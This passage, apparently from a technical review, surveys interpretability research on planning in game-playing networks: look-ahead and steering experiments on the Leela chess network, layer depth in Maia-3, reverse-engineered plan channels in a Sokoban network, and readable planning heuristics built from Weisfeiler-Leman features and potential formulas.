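A commenter on Jenner's post argued that even "look-ahead" overstates what Leela does, because it may only have learned patterns that span several moves. It might first learn that the knight move to g6 tends to be good when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Its output would then depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would damage that output just as it would if the network looked ahead. The difference would appear only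 with a combination of pieces that training never covered, which a network that looks ahead should handle by working through the moves and one that has stored patterns should get wrong.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A network might learn a pattern for one corner of the board, for every corner, for all rook checkmates, or for any trapped piece, and each broader pattern is more like a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads do the same job in many positions.

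The critic is right that patching cannot settle this, since h4 should matter under both accounts. The shared heads are evidence against a large collection of unrelated patterns, but they don't show how well Leela would handle an unfamiliar combination. As a more direct test, the critic proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, while leaving one tactical theme out of the checkmate examples only. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict checkmates with that theme, because it has learned the moves that lead to them. Because both predictions would rely on the same layers, Jenner expected a network to pass on a narrow theme whether or not it looked ahead, so the two disagreed about what the result would mean.

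*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. A probe also found the target square of the seventh move more often than it did in a random network, although its accuracy was low. The head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere, whether this pattern starts at the first move or later in the line. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it does not.

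To test whether Leela takes more than one line into account, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This shows that information about both lines affects the output, which the earlier experiments had not tested. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Lowering the probability of one first move therefore raises the other's, even if the network evaluates each line separately. L12H12 did appear to handle the two lines independently. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

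### Solutions that the final output drops

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles where Leela computes the right continuation but does not play the right move. They used a method called the logit lens to read a choice of move from every layer of the same network. To read layer 10, for example, they set the output of every later attention and feed-forward stage to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head.

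The moves chosen this way get better in later layers, but unevenly. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network. Early layers tend to favour captures, later ones tend to favour checks, and layers after that tend to favour less obvious moves.

The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if the right move is the top choice at some layer but not in the final output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done, and also required Leela to find the rest of the solution once the first move had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. In one forgotten puzzle, Black can win by sacrificing a rook, but Leela gives check with it instead, which leads to a roughly equal position.

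| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice | 71.7% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook check | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% |

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela chooses a quiet move instead. In 97.0%, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after Leela's move. With the rook sacrifice, the estimates are 97.9% after the sacrifice and 0.8% after Leela's move.

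In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives Black only a 4.5% chance of winning, so both heads miss the sacrifice there. The 97.0% comes from comparing positions one move later, so the two heads don't contradict each other as they did in tic-tac-toe. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the average chance of winning rises from 21.6% before the right move to 75.6% after it. A search can therefore find the solution once it tries the move. The engine played the right move in 78.3% of the forgotten puzzles with 32 nodes of search, and in 97.8% with 800 nodes.

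The network can favor the correct move at an intermediate layer without having worked out why it is correct. In another example, a queen sacrifice already had a probability of 63% after layer 0, when the network can hardly have found the checkmate that follows. The sacrifice is also a capture, which is probably why it ranked so high. Captures make up 77.9% of the solutions, so a preference for them will sometimes lead to the correct move without any calculation of what follows.

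Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe found it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They also examined 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move was still on top at layer 13. Cutting the key weight in L12H12 removed the right move from the top in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. The solution at layer 13 therefore depends on information about the third move in a substantial minority of these puzzles, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does in the rest.

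### Steering against safe play

The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they took a concept c from Stockfish 8, such as king safety, and computed how much each legal move m would change it. They then averaged these changes, using the probabilities π(m) that a layer gives to the moves:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)].

Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that raises king safety by 20 centipawns and 25% to one that lowers it by 40. The average change is then 15 − 10 = 5 centipawns, a slight preference for safety. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while their preference for moves that create threats declined.

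To test whether this preference causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations, a method called steering. They computed the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase Δc for the whole network, averaged over ordinary positions. They then pushed the activations of all 64 squares in the opposite direction. The best setting, applied after layer 13, made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, Leela also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

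Steering as early as layer 2 worked almost as well. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, about three quarters of the improvement still arose in the final layer. This suggests that steering mainly weakens whatever the final layer does to the solution, rather than producing a better solution earlier.

### Why the training target is not at fault

Leela is trained to reproduce the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search preferred safe moves in these positions, the network would match its training target by preferring them too. To check whether it did, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced Leela's training data.

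On average, the resulting target gave the right move 93.1% of the visits, and the right move ranked first in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed Leela towards the solution. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to the network and not to its objective. They think it likely that the positions never came up, and that Leela applies a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games. The tic-tac-toe errors had a similar explanation, since they were also worst in positions that training had covered poorly.

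The final layer usually helps. In puzzles that Leela solves, the median probability of the right move rises from 47% at layer 13 to 80% in the output, while in forgotten puzzles it falls from 26% to 16%. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right. Even so, removing the last layer would do more harm than good when Leela plays without search. A policy read from layer 13 gets 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles right but only 76.7% of those that Leela solves.

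### Skill level and the depth of attention

Which layers matter can also depend on how strongly a network plays. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied this in Maia-3, a transformer that imitates human players. Maia-3 has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and takes a player's Elo rating as an input, so changing the rating can make it play like a weaker or stronger person without changing any weights.

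Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. From this, Litman computed a causal centre of mass,

Σ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ,

where m_ℓ is the total size of the changes caused by removing heads in layer ℓ. If heads in layer 2 contribute 0.6 and heads in layer 6 contribute 0.2, the centre is at layer 3. If the contribution of layer 6 rises to 0.6, the centre moves to layer 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

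The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at the same time. The table shows how many layers deeper the centre moved between the lowest and highest ratings. For positions where the network plays the fork, the table also gives results for the network's best alternative and its most likely blunder that leaves a piece to be captured.

| Forking piece | Fork | Best alternative | Blunder |
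|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The centre moved deeper for every kind of move tested, even for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose. Confidence in a move therefore can't explain the shift. For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. A second measure that removes no heads gave a similar result. Litman also read the network layer by layer and found that a fork reached 75% of its final score in a later layer at higher ratings.

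Litman compares this with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead. The puzzle results do little to support that comparison. Relative to the best alternative move, the centre moved 0.15 layers deeper for checkmates in one, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three. For sacrifices, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. A deeper layer performs a later stage of the calculation, but that stage need not concern a later move in the game. Most of the results come from one network of 23 million parameters, though initial checks on a smaller and a larger version agreed with them.

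### When a change goes outside the usual range

Interventions often produce activations that no real position would. Suppose a small network computes

v = a₁ + max(0, a₂ − 50),

where a₁ is material and a₂ is mobility, and that mobility never exceeds 40 in a real game. Setting a₂ to 60 raises v by 10, so the intervention appears to show that the network uses mobility. In every real position, though, the second term is zero and the output is material alone. The experiment proves only that the weights connect a₂ to the output. To show that the network uses mobility when it plays, one would have to vary a₂ within its normal range.

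Steering Leela worked best with a large change to its activations. The vector added to each square was half as long as an average activation vector, which turns the activations by about 27 degrees if the two vectors are roughly perpendicular. Random directions, with the strength chosen in the same way, helped far less, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network.

The researchers added the same vector to every square in every puzzle, so the vector could not contain the solutions. The information that identifies the right move must come from the rest of the network. But steering could also succeed by making the network more likely to choose forceful moves in general. The first move of the solution is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and a position may offer only a few such moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation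 and found that it accounts for part of the effect. Three of the four safety concepts still worked better than their link to such moves would predict.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Any push towards aggression might therefore have led Leela to solve some of the recovered puzzles, whether or not it had already found the solution. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the 71.7% doesn't measure how many of them that preference causes.

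Patching stays closer to the normal range because it inserts activations from a run on another board. The combination can still be unnatural, as when one square's activations reflect a missing pawn while the others reflect its presence. Setting an attention weight to zero is less natural, because the weights for that square no longer add up to 1. The logit lens also creates an unnatural input, because it gives the policy head activations that have skipped the later stages. Playing strength rises steadily from layer to layer, which suggests that the lens's readings are meaningful overall, but any single reading may not be. Changing the rating given to Maia-3 is safer in this respect, because Litman used ratings within the range the network was trained on.

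An intervention that has no effect can mislead too, because another part of the network may do the same job. When Sandmann and colleagues cut only the key weight in L12H12, the right move lost its top rank in 29.9% of puzzles. The share rose to 44.4% when they also cut the corresponding weight in L13H3, a head in the next layer. Testing only the first head would have underestimated how often the solution depends on the third move, and there may be other routes that neither cut blocks.

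## Reconstructing the calculation from weights and features

The interventions on Leela showed that its output depends on information about later moves, but not how the network computes that information. Finding that out requires tracing the calculation through the weights. The most complete attempt to do this for a game-playing network used a much smaller network that plays Sokoban.

### A network that plays Sokoban

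In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 1.29 million parameters on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. The reward was +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The network had no built-in search and no model of the rules. It output a move and, through a value head, an estimate of the future reward.

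The network has three main layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. A layer updates a channel by taking weighted sums over the 3 × 3 block around each square, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, for every square. The network is recurrent, so its channels carry over from one step to the next, and the three layers run three times before every move.

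This memory is useful. If the network receives the opening position for six extra steps before it moves, it solves 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels instead of 76.6%.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used probes to look for a plan in the memory of another network of the same design. One probe took the 32 activations that one layer holds for a square and predicted the direction in which a box would next leave that square, if any box would. It did far better than a probe on the raw board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

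Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe on their own network to predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then changed the activations so that the probe read a different direction. The box followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases, or in 82.5% when counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The network therefore stores a plan and uses it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's channels and kernels to find out how it makes the plan.

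### How the network builds a plan

They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that store future movements, which they call path channels. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Twenty path channels concern boxes, ten concern the agent (the player's figure), and 29 combine several directions. A planned path is a chain of neighbouring active squares.

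Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Short-term channels hold the movements of roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels hold later ones. Once the first box has passed, the activation for the second moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

The network builds a path as follows.

1. Kernels that read the board activate the path channels near each box and each target.
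2. Other kernels extend these activations by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels pass an activation from one direction's channel to another's, which adds a turn. Because they are weaker, a path tends to turn only when it can no longer go straight.
3. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values, which stop the path from running through them.
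4. If a path runs into a dead end, the negative value there spreads back along it and erases it.
5. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

Consider a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 5. At first, the box-right channel is active on squares 1 and 5. After one extension it is active on 1, 2, 4 and 5, and after two it is active on all five. Extending from the box alone would take four rounds. The kernel would also activate square 6, but the negative value at the target cancels this.

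Step 4 relies on the same kernels as step 2, because a kernel that copies positive values along a path copies negative ones too. In one test level, the path growing from the target reached a junction and continued straight up. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back and weakened the path at the junction, which let the other branch grow and join the path from the box. When the researchers reran the level with the values at the second wall forced to be positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall.

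Step 5 makes small differences grow. Suppose that "down" and "right" have invented values of 0.50 and 0.40 on the same square, and that each update multiplies each value by 1.5 and subtracts 0.6 times the other's previous value. The values become 0.51 and 0.30 after one update and 0.59 and 0.14 after two, and "right" falls below zero after the third. In a level with two equally good routes, the real network settled on one within a few steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

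The agent's channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Four more channels pick out the next move on the agent's square, and another four spread it over the whole grid, where the final layers read it.

### Tests of the account

If the plan is stored in the path channels, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing the memory of the other channels. The researchers replaced the contents of a group of channels with what the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. The test measures only the effect of losing memory, so an important channel would appear unimportant if its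 contents were recomputed at every step.

They also edited channels according to their labels, to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
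| Agent movement, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are the least informative because their channels lie just before the output. The labels did little better than the probe for box movements, where the margins of error overlap, but much better for agent movements. The researchers attribute the lower score for agent movements to cases where the agent is pushing a box, because the box channels then determine the move.

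To test whether another training run would produce a different method, the researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the pattern of mutual suppression. The researchers checked the form of these networks' weights but did not repeat the interventions on them. The automatic labels were also imperfect. On the original network, they matched the manual labels for box and agent movement with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 73.7%.

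The most demanding test used levels much larger than any in training. The network solved the level with the two walls on a 20 × 20 grid but failed on a 40 × 40 version. It failed because activations in the path channels faded as the path grew, and the path stopped after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the memory-update kernels by 1.2 kept the activations from fading, and the network solved the 40 × 40 level. A small probe had to replace the final layers, which accept only the original grid size. With a factor of 1.4, the activations became chaotic and the plan got stuck.

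A merely descriptive label would not have suggested this repair. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. If those kernels alone extended a path, scaling them should have been enough.

### What stayed unexplained

Twenty-one channels have no label. The paper's table describes them as not very useful, but the main text of the first version says their activations are sometimes important, apparently on harder levels. They may also contain part of the plan. A formula based only on the current board predicts their activations with a correlation of about 16%, which rises to 40% when the formula also includes future movements. The figures are similar, at 23% and 48%, for the 29 channels that combine several directions.

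The account also does not explain how the network decides to leave one box half-way and push another. Moving the agent by a single square can change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason. Averaging over many extension kernels gives a clean pattern that most individual kernels don't show. The analysis also mostly leaves out the cell state, one part of the network's memory, although replacing it with its average cut performance by 21%.

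### Did the network learn a value function?

The full title of the first version said that the researchers had found "a transition model and value function". A transition model describes how each action changes the state, and the extension kernels fit this description fairly well. A value function estimates the total future reward. The researchers based their claim to have found one on the strengths of the path activations, which determine when the network abandons a path and which of two paths survives.

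The published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), has neither term in its title. Its abstract describes the same negative values and backtracking, but it does not mention a value function, and it says that the kernels represent only "part of a learned transition model". But an appendix still lists a value function among the components of search attributed to the network, and the researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, mention "sort of a value function".

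The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Suppose two routes bring a box to the same target, one in 10 steps and the other in 20. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the shorter route yields 1.0 more, and a value function should reflect that difference. But the first version reports that the path activations do not capture the length of a plan. The network tends to select shorter routes because they connect first. The experiments with the wall and with the two equal routes show that the activations act as scores in a competition between paths, but not that these scores estimate reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had also tried and failed to train a probe to find the value of each plan.

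The network's value head is its real counterpart to a chess program's learned evaluation, because training pushes its output towards the future reward. The study explains this part least. The first version offers one guess, that the value head counts the active squares in the path channels.

The wording also affects the larger claim, made in the first version and the slides, that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by searching for good plans. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. The later work does show rival paths existing side by side and a mechanism that selects one, but this counts as search only if competition between local activations counts as evaluating outcomes.

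### Sparse features in Leela

Leela is too large for anyone to inspect in this way, and its individual activations are harder to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, therefore trained simpler layers to imitate Leela's own. For each feed-forward stage they used a transcoder. If x is the stage's input for one square, the transcoder computes

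z = TopK(W_E x + b_E),  ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

The first formula computes a score for each of many thousands of features and sets all but the K largest scores to zero. The second multiplies each remaining feature's fixed vector by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b so that ŷ is close to the stage's real output y.

For example, suppose four features have scores of 0.2, 3, −1 and 2, and K = 2. Only the second and fourth remain. If their vectors are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and b_D is zero, then ŷ = 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.5, 1) = (4, 2). The second feature contributes (3, 0) and the fourth contributes (1, 2), so without the fourth ŷ would be (3, 0). If the real output were (4.2, 1.9), the reconstruction would leave an error of (0.2, −0.1) unexplained.

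Attention stages need a different replacement because they move information between squares. Lin and colleagues used sparse attention features, each of which moves a single number. Its activation on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that square i pays to square j, and w is a fixed list of weights. Each term of the sum shows how much square j contributed, so one can see, for instance, that a feature active on h7 got its information from a bishop on d3.

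Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a feature responded to the same kind of thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, sparse attention features 3.73 and Leela's original neurons 2.05.

### What precision and recall say about a label

To label a feature, the researchers guessed a rule from the squares where it was most active, then tested the rule on other activations. Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

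| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Square where Leela's preferred move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square where Leela's preferred move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square that an opposing rook defends along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square of the same colour as the own king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
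| Value above 0.8 (active on every square) | 89.9% | 41.6% |

High precision with low recall means that the label is true but too broad. Out of 1,000 squares where a preferred move starts, the feature in the third row is active on about 17, and it is active on only about two other squares. It probably detects one kind of starting square, and other features cover the rest. Lin and colleagues call this feature splitting. Someone who knows only the label cannot predict when the feature will be active, and learning that it is inactive gives them almost no information about the position. A better label would add whatever distinguishes the 17 squares from the other 983, which should raise recall without lowering precision.

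Precision also depends on how common the condition is. Half the squares on the board have the colour of the king's square, so even a random feature would score 50% on that rule. Mate threats are rare, so 67% is well above chance. The feature for a high value, in the last layer, is the only one in the table that directly concerns the evaluation, and it mostly restates the output without explaining it.

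### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues used these features to examine a position where White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. Without search, Leela gives this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

For each move, the researchers subtracted one feature's contribution at a time from the original network's activations and recorded how the probability of the move changed. They kept the features with the largest effects and linked those that influenced one another. They call the result a reasoning pathway, and each pathway describes one move in one position.

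The mate works because the bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting that link in all three lowered the probability of the mate only from 28.8% to 23.4%, probably because other features carry the same information. Subtracting twice the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the contribution instead of removing it, which may take the activations outside their normal range.

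The mate also works because a knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from defending h7. The feature for squares that a rook defends was active on g7 but not on h7. Its inactivity on h7 is weak evidence that Leela represents the square as undefended, since the feature is inactive on about three quarters of the squares that satisfy its label. The stronger evidence is that the probability of the mate fell to 9.3% when the researchers copied the activation from g7 to h7.

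Lin and colleagues also tried to explain why Leela prefers the pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2 from the board raised the mate to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6%. They conclude that Leela gives too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn. They suggest that without the pawn, Leela treats the queen on h3 as unprotected and prefers to move it.

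This explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect. Removing a feature that detects a pawn is almost the same as removing the pawn, so their matching results don't explain why the pawn matters. When the researchers suppressed the feature thought to represent the queen's protection, the probability of the mating move rose by only 3.6 percentage points, out of a total rise of about 62. If the change had simply made queen moves more likely, the probability of capturing on d7 with the queen should also have risen, but it fell from 26.1% to 0.3%.

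Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for Leela's two top-ranked moves in many positions. Of the 100 most influential features for each move, the two moves typically shared about 13. They interpret this as evidence that Leela evaluates moves in parallel. The small overlap is partly a result of the design, since the policy head reads different squares for different moves.

### Comparing the two routes

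To produce the Sokoban account, people had to inspect every channel of a small network. The project grew out of a February 2023 experiment on a simpler network that also seemed to spread negative values from dead ends. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes that experiment. The full Sokoban account appeared more than two years after the experiment. The researchers note that even GPT-2 small, an early language model, has about a hundred times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, and they ask whether their network could serve as a test case for automating this kind of analysis.

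The method should in principle work on any transformer. Training the sparse layers is already automatic, but labelling their features is not, and language models do not yet label them reliably. Feature numbers in Leela run above 16,000 within a single layer, so there are hundreds of thousands of features in all, but the study's table of tested labels covers 21. Some features have no clear interpretation, and the difference between ŷ and y has no label.

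The extension kernels are the same on every square and in every level, so a correct description of them also applies to levels nobody has examined. A reasoning pathway, by contrast, has to be rebuilt for each move in each position, and a pattern found in one position may not recur in the next.

A mistake in the description of the Sokoban kernels should lead to wrong predictions on new levels. The partial success of scaling only the path kernels illustrates this. A stricter test would be to write the described steps as an ordinary program and compare its plans with the network's. At present, the plans would differ at least where the network switches between boxes.

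In Leela, low precision or recall reveals a wrong feature label, but a wrong explanation of a position is harder to detect. Among thousands of features, some will change the output in a direction that fits almost any explanation. A failed intervention doesn't refute the explanation either, as the example of the bishop on d3 shows. Stating the expected effect size in advance, repeating the test on similar positions, and comparing the result with interventions on randomly chosen features would help.

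## Heuristics built to be readable

The Sokoban and Leela studies each analysed a network that had already been trained. Another approach is to restrict the learner from the start so that it produces a formula or program people can read. That formula or program is itself the heuristic, whereas a formula fitted to an existing network can disagree with the network. Most work of this kind comes from automated planning, where problem descriptions already name the objects and their relations, such as which block stands on which.

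### From a state to a list of counts

Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024), in *Return to Tradition*, introduced Weisfeiler-Leman features for building readable heuristics. A fixed procedure turns each state into a list of counts, and training sets only the weights of a formula over those counts.

In a Blocksworld problem with three blocks, an arm can move one block at a time. Block A starts on block B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The shortest plan takes four actions: lift A, put it on the table, lift B, and put it on C.

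1. Draw a graph with a node for each block, each fact that is true in the state, and each goal. Connect every fact to the blocks it mentions, and label the edges so that "A is on B" differs from "B is on A". Here there are seven nodes: three blocks, three true facts and one goal. (The example leaves out the facts about which blocks are clear and whether the arm is empty.)
2. Give each node a colour. All blocks start with the same one. The colour of a fact depends on its type and on whether it is a goal already reached, a goal not yet reached, or true without being a goal.
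3. Recolour each node according to its old colour and the colours of its neighbours. A, B and C now have three different colours. B's new colour means "a block on the table that has a block on it and must still go onto another block".
4. Repeat step 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Count how often each colour occurred over all the rounds.
6. Fit a formula h(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + …, where each c is a count and each w a weight.

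With one round of recolouring and the invented weights below, four counts give the exact cost at every step of the plan.

| State | Unreached "on" goals (weight 2) | Blocks with B's colour from step 3 (weight 2) | Held blocks with no goal (weight 1) | Held blocks that must go onto another (weight −1) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Arm holds A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
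| A on the table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Arm holds B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B on C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second weight adds two actions for each block that is stuck under another and has to move, one to lift the obstacle and one to put it down. The names of the blocks have no effect. Chen (2025) points out in *Symmetry-Invariant Novelty Heuristics via Unsupervised Weisfeiler-Leman Features* that states differing only in the names of equivalent objects get identical counts.

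### Why thousands of weights are still hard to read

A colour describes a node's surroundings exactly. If another block also had to end up on B, B would have a different colour with its own weight. The simple idea that an obstacle adds two actions is therefore spread over many weights, and a model for a realistic domain can have thousands of them.

Some counts are also redundant. Every "on" goal mentions exactly two blocks, so the count of unreached "on" goals before recolouring always equals the count of their new colour afterwards. The fit can therefore split the total weight between these two colours in any way, as it can with perfectly correlated concepts in a surrogate.

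More rounds make the colours harder to describe. Information takes two rounds to travel from one block to another, because it passes through a fact. After four rounds, a block's colour can depend on blocks two steps away and on all the facts that connect them.

The formula may have no weight for some features that matter. If the training problems never had more than five packages at one location, a location with six gets a colour that did not occur in training, so it has no effect on the formula's result. One remedy is to record only which kinds of neighbours a node has, not how many of each.

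*WLPlan* (Chen, 2024) presents software that stores the colours and weights in a readable text file, so anyone can trace a weight back to its pattern. This is not possible for a weight in the middle of a neural network. Understanding what several thousand weights do together is still much harder than tracing one.

### A million planning runs

In the million-run study, Chen varied six design choices, including the number of rounds, the recolouring algorithm and the method of fitting the weights. Chen tested the resulting 1,152 combinations on 900 problems from ten domains, with a minute per problem.

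Small models worked best. The best combination used the basic recolouring algorithm, one round, the coarser record of neighbours, and a step that removes duplicate and rare features. It solved 447 problems. The original design, which used four rounds, solved 398, and no combination with eight rounds solved more than 400. Three more elaborate recolouring algorithms, which can tell more states apart, solved at most 314.

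Chen attributes this to speed, because a simpler formula lets the search examine more states. The one-minute limit probably strengthened the effect. Blocksworld was an exception, with at most 50 problems solved after one round and 66 after two. The second round may help because it takes two rounds to tell whether the block underneath is itself in the right place.

The best models were therefore also among the easiest of their kind to read, because a colour after one round describes only an object and the facts about it. However, they learned to rank states rather than estimate costs, so a weight of 2 does not mean two actions.

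Across all ten domains combined, no training measure correlated with the number of problems solved at 0.5 or more in either direction. Within single domains, some correlations were strong but had opposite signs. For one fitting method, the correlation between training score and problems solved was above 0.9 in Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches, and below −0.7 in Ferry. So a good fit to the training data is a poor reason to trust a formula in search, even if every term is readable.

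### A complete formula and its proof

A potential heuristic is also a weighted sum of features, but it can be short enough to print. In *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Francès, Corrêa and colleagues (2019) build the features from logical descriptions of objects. For example, the description "nut and not tightened" picks out the loose nuts, and the feature is the number of loose nuts.

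Their formula for Spanner is one of the clearest. In this domain, a man walks along a one-way chain of locations to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. He can pick up spanners on the way, and each one works only once. The heuristic is

h(s) = |S₁| + |S₂| + dist(S₃, link, S₄) + 2|S₅|,

where

- |S₁| is the number of spanners he has not picked up,
- |S₂| is the number of loose nuts,
- dist(S₃, link, S₄) is the number of steps from the man to the loose nuts (0 if none are left), and
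- |S₅| is the number of spanners he has walked past and can no longer reach.

Suppose the gate is two steps away and has two loose nuts. There is one spanner where the man stands and another at the next location. Then h = 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6. Picking up the first spanner lowers h to 5. Walking on without it shortens the distance by 1 but adds 2 for the spanner left behind, so h rises to 7.

Francès and colleagues prove two properties for every problem of this type, whatever its size. They call a state alive if it is reachable and solvable but not a goal.

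1. In every alive state, some action lowers h by at least 1. If there is a spanner at the man's location, he can pick it up. If there is none and he is not at the gate, he can walk on. At the gate, he can tighten a nut.
2. No action that lowers h makes the problem unsolvable. The only dangerous action is walking away from a spanner. It reduces the distance by 1 but adds at least 2, so h rises.

A program that always takes an action that lowers h the most will therefore reach the goal without backtracking. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of objects. The proof also shows why the last weight isn't 0. If it were, leaving behind a spanner that the man needs would lower h.

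The proof does not show that h equals the exact cost or that the plan is the shortest. With one nut instead of two, h would be 5, but a plan that ignores the second spanner takes only four actions, so the heuristic is not admissible. Requiring exact values is much more demanding. Correa and Pommerening (2019) found in *An Empirical Study of Perfect Potential Heuristics* that formulas with exact values may be hard to find even for simple tasks.

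Francès and colleagues also learn formulas like the handwritten one for Spanner. A solver finds weights that satisfy both properties in all the states of some small problems, while keeping the logical descriptions as short as possible. In Spanner, it selected five features from 904 candidates in about three minutes. In three of the four domains they tried, the researchers proved by hand that the learned formula works for every problem. In the fourth, VisitAll, it works only on maps where no two places are too far apart.

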